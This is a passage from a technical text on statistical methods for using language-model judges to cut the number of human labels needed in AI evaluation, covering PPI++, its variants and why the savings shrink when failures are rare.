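On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and each judge's answers replaced the answer key. The factor was below two, often well below, for almost every pairing of judge and model, including some in which the judge was stronger than the model. It exceeded two only when the strong judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The judges made far fewer errors than Llama 2 7B did, so the limit of two did not apply.

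They found similar results elsewhere:

- **MT-Bench**, on which experts compare two models' replies to the same prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.
- **TruthfulQA**, a test built around common misconceptions. The factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.
- **The 57 subjects within MMLU.** When Claude judged GPT-4, which was the weaker of the two, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects. When Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4, it did so in only one.

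Replacing yes/no verdicts with graded scores helped a little. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the model's answer always gave a higher factor than using its single best answer. The factor still stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

Dorner and colleagues point out several ways around the limit. The judge may make far fewer errors than the model when checking an output is much easier than producing a good one, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialized judge. Companies also deploy weaker models to save money, and a strong judge can save many labels when evaluating those. The theorems also assume that the evaluator picks outputs for human labelling uniformly at random, and a later section covers methods that choose them selectively.

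### Savings measured in 2026

Arawjo measured the saving in simulations for evalstats, a Python package for analysing small AI evaluations. The simulations covered yes/no labels, ratings and continuous scores, with 1,000 judged items in each dataset. For each combination of judge and number of human labels, Arawjo calculated how many labels a human-only test would need to detect a difference as often as the test that also used the judge.

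| ρ² | Factor from the formula, unlimited judge labels | Factor in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.06 in the worst case |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.57 on average, 1.36 in the worst case |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | About 2.3 |

Arawjo recommends aiming for ρ² of at least 0.4, which is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, and not using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The formula still gives a small gain below 0.2, so the lower threshold is a practical judgment about when the saving is worth the effort. The two thresholds correspond to roughly 0.6 and 0.43 in Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance. For yes/no labels, kappa equals ρ when the judge flags exactly as often as people do. Otherwise, a positive ρ is higher than kappa.

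Many real judges fall below these thresholds. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied automatic scores for machine translation, using data from WMT, an annual translation competition. They wanted to estimate the difference in quality between two systems, so the savings depend on the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences on the same sentences. On five datasets, the best automatic score would save only 9% to 19% of human labels, reducing the number needed by a factor of 1.10 to 1.23. GEMBA-MQM, a language-model judge, would save 9% on English-to-Chinese translation. The older BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, would save between 0.3% and 1.4% on four of the datasets.

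A score can rank whole systems well and still save almost no human labels. On the English-to-Chinese data, a score called eBLEU had a correlation of 0.91 with human judgments of the systems' average quality, but would save only 1% of labels. Errors on individual sentences determine how many labels a score saves, and averaging over many sentences hides those errors.

Automatic scores also correlate less with human scores when comparing two systems than when rating one. Gao and colleagues found average correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 for single systems, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems. One likely reason is that some sentences are hard for every system. An automatic score that reflects this difficulty correlates better with human scores for a single system, but most of that benefit disappears when the evaluator subtracts one system's score from another's.

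In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) report a case in which using the judge made an estimate less precise. Their judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They used it to help estimate how often people rated replies as helpful in one dataset, and how often people preferred the second of two coding replies in another. People labelled 10% of the items. The table gives the change in effective sample size compared with human labels alone, so +39% is a factor of 1.39 and −40% is a factor of 0.6.

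| Judge | Helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | Coding preferences (HelpSteer3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | +2% | −40% |
| After recalibrating its output probabilities | +21% | +26% |
| After Human-Residual Steering | +38% | +39% |

Human-Residual Steering trains a small correction to the judge's internal activations so that its probabilities match the spread of human ratings. The 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in every case, including the one with the 40% loss, so the poor judge reduced precision without introducing bias.

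The loss is consistent with the guarantee that PPI++ with the best weight never does worse than human labels alone, because Lyu and colleagues used a different estimator, one for which they decided independently for each item whether a person would label it. Its variance depends on the average squared gap between the human label and the weighted judge score, so a constant offset in the judge's scores makes it less precise. PPI with a fixed number of human labels cancels such an offset. Their estimator's sensitivity to offsets probably explains much of the raw judge's loss and some of the benefit of recalibration.

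### Why savings fall short of the formula

The simplest reason is that the judged set is finite. At ρ² = 0.4, the formula that assumes unlimited judge labels gives a factor of 1.67. If people label 100 of the 1,000 items, the formula for a finite judged set gives 1.56, almost the same as the average measured in the evalstats simulations.

When there are few human labels, PPI++ can also produce intervals that are too narrow, because it estimates both its weight and its variance from those same labels. Some of the apparent saving in very small studies is therefore not real. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons of two equally good systems with 20 human-labelled items and 800 judge-labelled ones. A test that should have reported a false difference 5% of the time did so 7% to 12% of the time. When the test used the true variances and covariance instead of estimates, the rate fell to 4% to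 5%.

The evaluator also has to estimate ρ. If 100 labelled outputs give ρ² = 0.4, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.25 to 0.54, though the approximation is rough for yes/no labels. Over that range, the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, so a small pilot study can't reliably predict how many labels the judge will save.

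Calculations of how many labels a judge saves can leave out some of the human labels used. An evaluator who adjusts the judge's prompt by comparing its verdicts with human labels needs a separate set for that. Lyu and colleagues used labels to train their correction and then labelled 40% of each test set for calibration, both in addition to the 10% in their main comparison. They caution against generalizing from their two related tasks. The extra labelling is easier to justify if the evaluator can reuse the judge many times.

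Disagreement among reviewers also lowers the ceiling. Suppose each output gets a label from one randomly chosen reviewer, and two reviewers' labels on the same output have a correlation of 0.6. Even a judge whose score always equalled the exact share of reviewers who would call the output a failure would have ρ² = 0.6, which gives a factor of 2.5, and a yes/no judge could do no better.

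## Variants of the estimator

PPI++ uses one weight, λ, which the evaluator estimates from the human labels. One weight is enough when there are a few hundred human labels and the judge gives yes/no answers that are about equally reliable on all outputs. It wastes information when the judge gives graded scores or is much better on some kinds of output than on others. With only a few dozen human labels, the estimated weight can be so far off that using the judge makes the estimate worse. Researchers have proposed variants for each of these cases.

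### Graded scores

Many judges can give a grade from 1 to 5 or a probability instead of a yes/no label, and PPI++ accepts these scores. The flag rates p₁ and p₂ become average scores, and λ converts a difference in score into a change in the estimated failure rate. Because λ is a single number, a given difference in score has the same effect anywhere on the scale.

Suppose a judge grades outputs 1, 2 or 3, each a third of the time. People find no failures among outputs graded 1 or 2, but 60% of those graded 3 are failures. The overall failure rate is 20%, and the best λ for a very large judged set is 0.3. PPI++ therefore treats each one-grade increase as adding 30 percentage points to the failure rate, although going from 1 to 2 adds nothing and going from 2 to 3 adds 60. With these grades, ρ² is 0.375, so the label-saving factor is 1.6. If the evaluator replaces the grades 1, 2 and 3 with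 the failure rates 0, 0 and 0.6, ρ² rises to 0.5 and the factor to 2.

Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, call this replacement recalibration. Let m(J) be the estimated chance of failure given the judge's score, and let m₁ and m₂ be its averages over the labelled and judged sets. The estimate is

θ̂ = h + λ(m₂ − m₁).

When three grades are equally common, with failure rates a, b and c, and the judged set is very large, the paper's formula implies that recalibration lowers the variance by a further (2b − a − c)²/(18n). This reduction is zero only when the middle grade's failure rate, b, is halfway between a and c.

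Recalibration cannot help with a plain yes/no label, because there is only one step. Any function of such a label can be written as

m(J) = m(0) + [m(1) − m(0)] × J.

The constant m(0) cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other, leaving the original label times a number. λ is already the best multiplier. This is consistent with the proofs in the previous section that PPI++ is optimal for yes/no labels.

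The evaluator has to learn m from human labels, and Ji and colleagues split the labelled set to do this safely:

1. Divide the labelled set at random into three equal parts.
2. Use one part for a rough first estimate of the target. This matters for targets such as regression coefficients, but it cancels out for a failure rate.
3. On another part, fit a model that predicts the human label from the judge's score.
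4. Apply the model to the remaining part and to the judged set, estimate λ on that remaining part, and calculate θ̂.
5. Rotate the roles of the three parts and average the three estimates.

The split is necessary because a flexible model fits its training labels too closely, so its predictions on those outputs would differ systematically from its predictions on the judged set. Keeping λ in the formula ensures that, in large samples, the variance is no higher than with human labels alone, even if the recalibration m is badly fitted.

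Ji and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 wine reviews. GPT-5.4 nano read each review and chose one of five grades from "very bad" to "very good", and the trusted label was the reviewer's own rating out of 100. To reach a given precision in estimating how ratings vary with price, the human-only method needed 2,457 ratings, PPI++ needed 2,389 and recalibrated PPI needed 1,875. Across four levels of precision, recalibrated PPI needed 18% to 22% fewer labels than PPI++. Some of this gain may come from the wine's price and region, which the recalibration could also use. In tests on toxic comments and chest X-rays, the reduction was only 4% to 6%. All three tests estimated regression coefficients, and most used well over a thousand human labels.

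A simpler form of recalibration sorts the scores into bins and corrects each bin separately. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five bins and 300 human labels on two summarization tasks and two question-answering tasks. It estimated an average of human labels, which is closer to a failure rate. The interval widths imply that binning needs 19% and 11% fewer human labels than PPI++ on the question-answering tasks, 2% fewer on one summarization task and no fewer on the other. With about 100 human labels, binning did no better than plain PPI, because each bin then held only about 20. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) also forms its groups from the judge's scores, and a later section covers how to choose outputs within such groups for human labelling.

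### The cost of estimating the weight

Estimating λ weakens the guarantee that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact increase in error from estimating λ when the judged set is very large.

The result is simplest when human and judge scores both follow a bell curve. Relative to the human-only variance, the variance of PPI++ is then

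1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

The first part, 1 − ρ², is the variance with a known weight. The rest is the cost of estimating the weight. PPI++ beats the human-only estimate only if the cost is smaller than the saving, which requires

ρ > 1/√(n − 2), or equivalently n > 2 + 1/ρ².

If the judge's scores are unrelated to the human scores, the best weight is zero. The estimated weight is almost never exactly zero, which raises the estimator's variance to 1 + 1/(n − 1) times the human-only variance.

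These formulas apply when the evaluator uses all n labels both to estimate λ and to calculate the result. In cross-fitting, the evaluator instead estimates λ on half of the labels, applies it to the other half, swaps the halves and averages the two results. Each estimate of λ then comes from only n/2 labels, so n/2 replaces n in the formulas. The minimum correlation becomes 1/√(n/2 − 2), and the variance at zero correlation becomes 1 + 2/(n − 2) times the human-only variance.

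| Human labels | Minimum ρ | Minimum ρ, cross-fitting | Extra variance if ρ = 0 | Extra variance if ρ = 0, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A judge with ρ = 0.1 is therefore useful only with more than 102 human labels, or more than 204 with cross-fitting. With ρ = 0.3, 14 labels are enough, or 28 with cross-fitting. An evaluator with a few hundred labels will rarely fall short of these thresholds, and the loss from falling short is small. Arawjo's advice not to bother with a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2 is much stricter, since it corresponds to ρ = 0.45.

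These minimum correlations are only a guide for yes/no labels, which don't follow a bell curve. Mani and colleagues also derived an exact variance for cross-fitting that holds for any kind of label. It equals the variance with a known weight plus two terms. The main term is the expected squared error in the estimated covariance, divided by n × Var(J). If that expected squared error is larger than the square of the true covariance, PPI++ does worse than human labels alone. The other term arises because cross-fitting uses each half of the labels both to estimate a weight and to calculate a result. The factor of 1 + 2/(n − 2) at zero correlation is exact whenever the human and judge labels are independent.

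For Judge A at a failure rate of 20%, the exact formula gives a label-saving factor of 1.26 with 20 human labels, 1.74 with 50 and 2.12 with 200. The factor would be 2.29 if the weight were known. So even a good judge loses most of its value with only 20 human labels.

Mani and colleagues suggest calculating, at the planning stage, which method will have the lowest variance. For yes/no labels, the evaluator bases this calculation on a guessed range for each of the judge's flag rate, its precision and the failure rate among outputs it passes. In their example, PPI++ had the lowest variance across the whole range with 50 human labels, but no method did with 20.

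Using the same labels twice also introduces a small bias. For yes/no labels, their formula for the bias reduces to −λ*(1 − 2p)/n, so the estimate is too low on average when the judge flags fewer than half of the outputs. If the labelled set happens to contain too many flagged outputs, the estimated weight tends to be too high and the downward adjustment too large, while if it contains too few, the weight tends to be too low and the upward adjustment too small. Cross-fitting removes this bias, which for Judge A at a failure rate of 20% is about 2.3 percentage points with 20 human labels and 0.2 points with 200.

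The other, more serious problem, described in the previous section, is that intervals can be too narrow. The usual variance estimate never exceeds the human-only one, even when the true variance is higher, so the interval looks better regardless of the judge's quality. On protein-structure data, with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 trusted labels, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals with better coverage, but its estimates tended to be less accurate.

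### Shrinking the weight

An evaluator with very few labels can reduce the harm from a badly estimated λ by pulling it towards zero. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, observed that the formula for λ is the slope of an ordinary regression of human labels on judge labels. Ridge regression, a standard remedy for unstable slopes, adds a positive number α to the denominator:

λ = Cov(Y, J) / [(1 + n/N)(Var(J) + α)].

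The evaluator chooses α by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts human labels left out of the fit.

The adjustment shrinks λ most when Var(J) is small, which is when λ is least reliable, because dividing by a small Var(J) magnifies any error in the estimated covariance. For a yes/no judge that flags a fraction p of outputs, Var(J) is p(1 − p), which is small when the judge rarely flags anything. With α = 0.04 and a very large judged set, a judge that flags 20% of outputs keeps 80% of its weight, while one that flags 2% keeps a third. For Judge A at a failure rate of 20%, shrinking a correct weight from 0.75 to 0.6 would raise the variance by only 5%.

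Eyre and Madras tested this on over 50,000 prompts and answers from several language models, which people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. For each labelled-set size, they drew a small labelled set and 1,000 judged outputs 350 times. On one model's outputs, PPI++ had up to 20% more error than human labels alone, roughly equivalent to discarding 30% of the labels. With ridge shrinkage, the error was instead 10% lower than with human labels alone, a label-saving factor of about 1.2. On another model's outputs, PPI++ reduced the error by about 30%, and shrinkage did about as well. The best weights for the two models were similar, but Var(J) was twice as large for the second, which fits the explanation above.

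The benefit was largest with about 20 human labels. As the labelled set grew, ridge shrinkage and PPI++ gave increasingly similar results. Eyre and Madras also tried recalibrating the judge by fitting a two-parameter S-shaped curve from its score to the chance of failure. This performed about as well as ridge shrinkage in small samples. It did worse when the labelled set was nearly as large as the judged set, until they scaled it down by the same factor of 1 + n/N.

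### Bayesian intervals

Hofer and colleagues avoid the bell-curve approximation by simulating the uncertainty in each part of the estimate. For a yes/no judge, they use the previous section's formula for θ, which combines the flag rate with the failure rates among flagged and passed outputs.

Take the first labelled set in the section on prediction-powered inference. Reviewers found 38 failures among the 46 outputs that Judge A flagged and 10 among the 154 that it passed, and Judge A flagged 2,000 of the 10,000 judged outputs. The calculation has three steps:

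1. Describe the uncertainty in each of the three rates with a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. The standard choice adds half a case to each count, giving Beta(38.5, 8.5) for the failure rate among flagged outputs, Beta(10.5, 144.5) for that among passed outputs and Beta(2000.5, 8000.5) for the flag rate.
2. Draw 10,000 values from each distribution and combine each set of three with the formula for θ.
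3. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The estimate is 21.8%, with an interval of about 18% to 26%. This interval can never extend below zero, whereas a textbook interval can when failures are few. The half cases have little effect here, but they have more when a group has only a few human labels.

The method also works when the judge sometimes answers "unknown" or gives an unreadable reply. The evaluator treats the AI outputs that receive such replies as a third group with its own failure rate.

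Without the added half cases, the point estimate is a version of PPI++. Write a and b for the observed failure rates among flagged and passed outputs in the labelled set. Then

h + (a − b)(p₂ − p₁) = p₂a + (1 − p₂)b,

so combining the two groups is the same as using a weight of λ = a − b. The Bayesian calculation changes the interval much more than the estimate, and it doesn't always change even that. Hofer and colleagues found that a Bayesian version of plain PPI gave virtually the same intervals as the ordinary one.

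The researchers tested the Bayesian intervals on four tasks, using 300 human labels and converting the judge's scores to yes/no labels. The Bayesian intervals were 5% to 17% narrower than intervals from the human labels alone. PPI++ intervals were 7% to 21% narrower, and they beat the Bayesian intervals on every task because PPI++ used the original scores. The Bayesian intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, except when the researchers used the labelled set both to learn how to group the scores and to choose the number of groups. In that case, coverage fell to between 86% and 92%.

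### Judges that are better on some outputs than others

A judge may be informative about code and useless on essays, and the essays then dilute the information about code. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, proposed filtered PPI, which uses the judge only where it points in the right direction. Let f(x) be the judge's label for output x minus the judge's average label, and let m(x) be the chance of failure for outputs like x. The rule is to keep the judge's label where

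(m(x) − θ) × f(x) > 0.

The filter keeps inputs where the judge's score is above its average and failures are more common than average, or where both are below average. The evaluator sets f(x) to zero for all other inputs. Applying the same filter to the labelled and judged sets keeps the estimate unbiased for any fixed filter and weight.

Suppose the pool consists of four equally large groups, with an overall failure rate of 20%:

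| Group | Failure rate | Failure rate minus 20% | f(x) | Keep the judge's label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, flagged | 60% | +40 points | +0.5 | Yes |
| Code, passed | 0% | −20 points | −0.5 | Yes |
| Essays, flagged | 10% | −10 points | +0.5 | No |
| Essays, passed | 10% | −10 points | −0.5 | Yes |

With a very large judged set, PPI++ has a label-saving factor of 1.16. Filtering raises it to 1.39, and recalibration using the exact failure rate of each group would raise it to 1.52. Filtering requires less knowledge than this recalibration, because the evaluator needs to know only whether each group's failure rate is above or below average. Xu and Sun prove that the chance of getting this wrong falls exponentially as the number of human labels per group grows.

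Xu and Sun tested the idea on 5,360 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which people preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview to its rival 76% of the time. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 72% of the comparisons, less than the 76% it would have reached by always choosing GPT-4. Its correlation with the human verdicts was only 0.18, so PPI++ could have had a factor of at most 1.03. Xu and Sun trained a classifier on the text to predict where the judge would agree with people, and filtered on its predictions instead of applying the rule above directly. With 100 to 500 human labels, the filtered estimate had a lower average squared error than PPI++ in every setting. Training the classifier also takes human labels.

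Another option is to fit a separate weight for each subgroup. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate a model's accuracy by subject or difficulty. It combines several signals, such as judge scores, the model's stated confidence and comparisons with other models, and uses ridge shrinkage because each subgroup has few human labels. The label-saving factor within a subgroup is 1/[1 − (1 − π)R²], where π is the share of outputs with human labels and R² is the share of the variation in those labels that the signals together explain.

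On eight benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times. For their formula to account for all of these gains, the signals would have to explain at least 63% to 91% of the variation, far more than most judges in the previous section did. All eight benchmarks have answer keys, so the gains may be smaller for failures that only a careful reader can recognize.

### Choosing a variant

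Evaluators have little reason to use anything other than PPI++ if they have at least 200 human labels and a yes/no judge whose quality is consistent across inputs. The table shows when the alternatives are worth considering.

| Variant | What it assumes | When it helps | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated PPI | Enough human labels to learn the chance of failure at each score | Graded scores with unequal steps | 18–22% fewer labels than PPI++ on wine reviews, 4–6% on two other tasks |
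| Five score bins | Several dozen human labels per bin | Graded scores with unequal steps | 0–19% fewer labels than PPI++ |
| Cross-fitting | Correlation above roughly 1/√(n/2 − 2) | Few labels, when coverage matters most | Better coverage than PPI++, but often larger errors |
| Ridge shrinkage | A weight that is too small does less harm than one that is too large | About 20 human labels, or a judge that rarely flags | 10% less error than human labels alone, where PPI++ had up to 20% more |
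| Bayesian intervals | A weak starting assumption about each rate | Yes/no judges, including those that sometimes abstain | Intervals 5–17% narrower than with human labels alone |
| Filtered PPI | The evaluator can tell where the judge points the right way | Judges of uneven quality | Lower squared error than PPI++ with 100–500 human labels |
| Separate weights by subgroup | Signals that explain much of the variation within each subgroup | Failure rates by subject or difficulty | Efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times on benchmarks with answer keys |

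## Why the saving vanishes when failures are rare

When a model fails on 20% of its outputs, Judge A reduces the number of human labels needed by more than half. With the same error rates, the judge saves about a tenth of the labels at a failure rate of 1%, and about a hundredth at 0.1%. For a yes/no judge, the share saved can't exceed ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge labels, and ρ² depends on how common failures are.

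### The correlation at a given failure rate

The formula for ρ² follows from the definitions. The reviewer and the judge both call an output a failure with probability θs, so the covariance of their labels is θs − θp, or θ(s − p). The human labels have variance θ(1 − θ) and the judge's labels have variance p(1 − p). Dividing the squared covariance by the two variances gives

ρ² = θ(s − p)² / [(1 − θ) p(1 − p)].

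At a failure rate of θ = 1%, Judge A flags 5.75% of outputs, so ρ² = 0.01 × 0.7425² / (0.99 × 0.0575 × 0.9425) = 0.103. The label-saving factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), is therefore 1.11.

In *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, Iyanda and Arief (2026) prove an equivalent formula. To estimate how often a power line will overload, they combine a few runs of a computationally demanding simulator with a lightweight classifier's predictions for many days. Their estimator is PPI++ under an older name, with the simulator in place of the human reviewer.

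There is also a shortcut. An earlier section wrote ρ² as

ρ² = (s − f) × (precision − failure rate among passed outputs).

When failures are rare and the judge flags few outputs, both of the subtracted numbers are usually small. Dropping them leaves

ρ² ≈ sensitivity × precision.

For Judge A at θ = 1%, this gives 0.8 × 0.139 = 0.111, close to the exact 0.103. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the matching limit, that ρ approaches the square root of sensitivity times precision as the number of correctly passed outputs grows and the other three counts stay fixed. Crall also checks the proof in Lean. Ecologists had already noticed this when measuring how often two species live in the same places. They wanted a measure that would not change when someone added sites where neither species lives.

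The shortcut leaves out two subtractions, so it is too optimistic for any judge that does better than guessing. The error is large when failures are common. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a check in which one author scored 200 responses without seeing the automated judge's labels. The judge agreed with the author on 80% of them, with a precision of 81.1% and a sensitivity of 76.0%. These figures imply that the judge caught 73 failures, missed 23, raised 17 false alarms and passed 87 acceptable responses. The shortcut gives ρ² = 0.62 and a factor of 2.6, but the exact values are 0.36 and 1.6.

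If that judge kept the same error rates on a model that fails 1% of the time, its precision would be 4.5% and ρ² would be 0.025, so it would save 2.5% of the human labels. The shortcut gives a ρ² of 0.034, which is a third too high, but the difference hardly matters at this level.

### False alarms swamp the flags

The table shows results for Judge A (s = 0.8, f = 0.05) as failures become rarer, assuming unlimited judge labels. The last column is for plain PPI, which uses λ = 1 at every failure rate.

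| Failure rate | Precision | Best λ | Label-saving factor, PPI++ | Human labels plain PPI needs, relative to using no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.75 | 2.29 | 0.5 times |
| 10% | 64% | 0.62 | 1.86 | 0.7 times |
| 5% | 46% | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.2 times |
| 2% | 25% | 0.24 | 1.22 | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 14% | 0.14 | 1.11 | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.016 | 1.01 | 48 times |

Judge A's sensitivity is the same in every row, but its precision falls sharply because it catches fewer failures while raising about as many false alarms. Knowing the flag rate very precisely then provides little information about θ.

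When θ is far below f, the formula simplifies to

ρ² ≈ θ(s − f)² / [f(1 − f)],

which for Judge A is about 12 times θ. Every halving of the failure rate therefore halves the share of labels saved. Iyanda and Arief show that the saving survives only if the false-alarm rate falls in proportion to θ. To save as much at θ = 1% as it does at 20%, Judge A would need a false-alarm rate of 0.33% instead of 5%. At θ = 0.1% it would need about 0.03%.

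The judge also saves a smaller share of the human labels when failures are rare, which is when the most labels are needed. Suppose the evaluator wants a 95% interval of plus or minus a tenth of the failure rate. At θ = 20%, this takes about 1,540 human labels alone, or 670 with Judge A. At θ = 1%, it takes about 38,000 alone, or 34,100 with Judge A. Judge A saves more labels at the lower rate (about 3,900, compared with 870), but the evaluator still needs about 50 times as many human labels as at the higher rate.

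### Plain PPI becomes harmful

Plain PPI is still unbiased when failures are rare, but it becomes imprecise, as the last column of the table shows. At θ = 1%, 300 human labels combined with Judge A give an estimate only as precise as 60 human labels alone.

A labelled set of 300 outputs contains on average 3 failures and about 15 false alarms. The number of failures typically varies by about 1.7 from one sample to another, and the number of false alarms by about 3.8. Plain PPI subtracts the judge's mean error on this set, so it replaces the noise from failures with the larger noise from false alarms.

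With Judge A, plain PPI breaks even at a failure rate of about 6%. Below that, ignoring the judge gives a better estimate. For a judge with equal miss and false-alarm rates, the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that both rates must be below about 1% for plain PPI to help when the failure rate is 1%.

PPI++ avoids most of this harm by shrinking the weight, to 0.14 for Judge A at θ = 1%. However, the evaluator has to estimate that weight from the same handful of failures. The exact variance formula that Mani and colleagues derived for cross-fitted PPI++ shows the cost:

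| Human labels (Judge A, θ = 1%) | Expected failures among them | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 3 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.08 |
| Weight known in advance | – | 1.11 |

With fewer than about 280 human labels, the estimate that uses Judge A is less precise than one that ignores it. An evaluator with a few hundred labels therefore gains essentially nothing from the judge at this failure rate, although the correlation suggests a 10% saving.

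Iyanda and Arief saw the same problem in their simulations. When a sample contained only about two outages, the estimated weight could increase the variance, and the intervals contained the true rate less often than advertised. Coverage was close to the advertised level once a sample contained about twenty outages. Collecting twenty failures would take about 2,000 human labels at θ = 1% and 20,000 at θ = 0.1%. A later section covers upper bounds that remain valid with few failures or none.

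### Missed failures set their own limit

Removing the false alarms does not make the saving unlimited. If f = 0, the flag rate is p = sθ, and the formula reduces to

ρ² = s(1 − θ)/(1 − sθ).

The label-saving factor is then (1 − sθ)/(1 − s), which approaches 1/(1 − s) as failures become rarer. The share of human labels saved is therefore almost equal to the judge's sensitivity, s. Judge B, which catches a fifth of failures and never raises a false alarm, can save at most a fifth of the human labels, however many outputs it labels.

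Every output Judge B flags is a real failure, so we can count the failures it catches in a large judged set. That set gives no information about the four-fifths of failures that Judge B misses, which are among the outputs it passes. Only people can find those, by reading a random sample in which missed failures are nearly as rare as failures overall.

Splitting the variance of the human labels shows where each judge leaves the evaluator uncertain:

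| Share of the variance | Judge A, θ = 20% | Judge A, θ = 1% | Judge B, θ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the judge's labels (ρ²) | 56% | 10% | 20% |
| Left among flagged outputs | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Left among passed outputs | 24% | 20% | 80% |

At θ = 1%, Judge B explains twice as much of the variance in the human labels as Judge A, although it catches a quarter as many failures. An evaluator who compared them on sensitivity alone would choose the worse judge for this purpose. With Judge A, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about which flags are real. Those flags make up less than 6% of the outputs, so having people label more of them would help, as a later section discusses. With Judge B, the remaining uncertainty is spread over the 99.8% of outputs that it doesn't flag.

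The advice about weights also reverses for Judge B. Its best weight at θ = 1% is 0.99, so plain PPI, which fixes the weight λ at 1, is almost ideal. Estimating the weight does harm because a labelled set of 300 contains no flagged output more than half the time. Under Mani and colleagues' formula, cross-fitted PPI++ has more than twice the variance of the human labels alone. An evaluator with good reason to believe that a judge almost never raises false alarms should fix λ at 1 before looking at the labels. For Judge A, the same choice would multiply the variance by five.

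### Escaping the limit of two

The factor-of-two limit applies unless the judge makes fewer errors than the model has failures. As an earlier section showed, this requires more than half of the judge's flags to be true failures.

To have precision above 50%, a judge must agree with people on more than 99% of outputs at θ = 1%, and on more than 99.9% at θ = 0.1%. Judge A's precision is above 50% only when the failure rate is above 5.9%. For the judge in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the threshold is 17.7%. When models rarely fail, the condition behind the limit therefore holds for nearly every judge with a false-alarm rate of even a few percent.

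A judge can avoid the limit and still save little. Judge B's flags are all correct, but its factor is only 1.25. When failures are rare, the factor exceeds two only if sensitivity times precision is above about one half, so both must be high.

The next table gives the label-saving factor for a range of judges, assuming unlimited judge labels and the best possible weight:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | θ = 20% | θ = 5% | θ = 1% | θ = 0.1% |
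|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3.73 | 1.81 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.29 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 80% | 1% | 3.50 | 2.70 | 1.54 | 1.06 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.11 | 4.39 | 3.44 | 1.55 |
| 80% | 0 | 4.20 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.80 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1% | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At θ = 1%, raising Judge A's sensitivity from 80% to 95% would lift the factor only from 1.11 to 1.17, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would lift it to 1.54. For a judge with no false alarms, only better sensitivity helps. The savings in the bottom rows are also fragile. A judge that catches a fifth of failures loses nearly all of its small saving if it flags even 1% of acceptable outputs.

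### Better thresholds and graded scores

Many judges produce a score, and the evaluator decides how high it must be to count as a flag. Moving that threshold can recover a good part of the loss from false alarms. Suppose that Judge A's flags come from such a score, and that 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures, divide like this:

| Score | Failures | Acceptable outputs | Share that are failures |
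|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Medium | 30 | 475 | 6% |
| Low | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |

Flagging both high and medium scores reproduces Judge A, with a factor of 1.11. Flagging only the high scores lowers the sensitivity from 80% to 50% but raises the factor to 1.55, because nearly all of the false alarms disappear. Keeping all three grades, and replacing each with its true failure rate, gives 1.58, so most of the gain comes from the stricter threshold.

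Iyanda and Arief recommend choosing the threshold that maximizes sensitivity times precision. They point out that developers usually tune classifiers for accuracy or for how well they rank cases, and neither is the right target for this estimate. To choose the threshold, the evaluator needs separate data with enough failures to measure sensitivity and precision.

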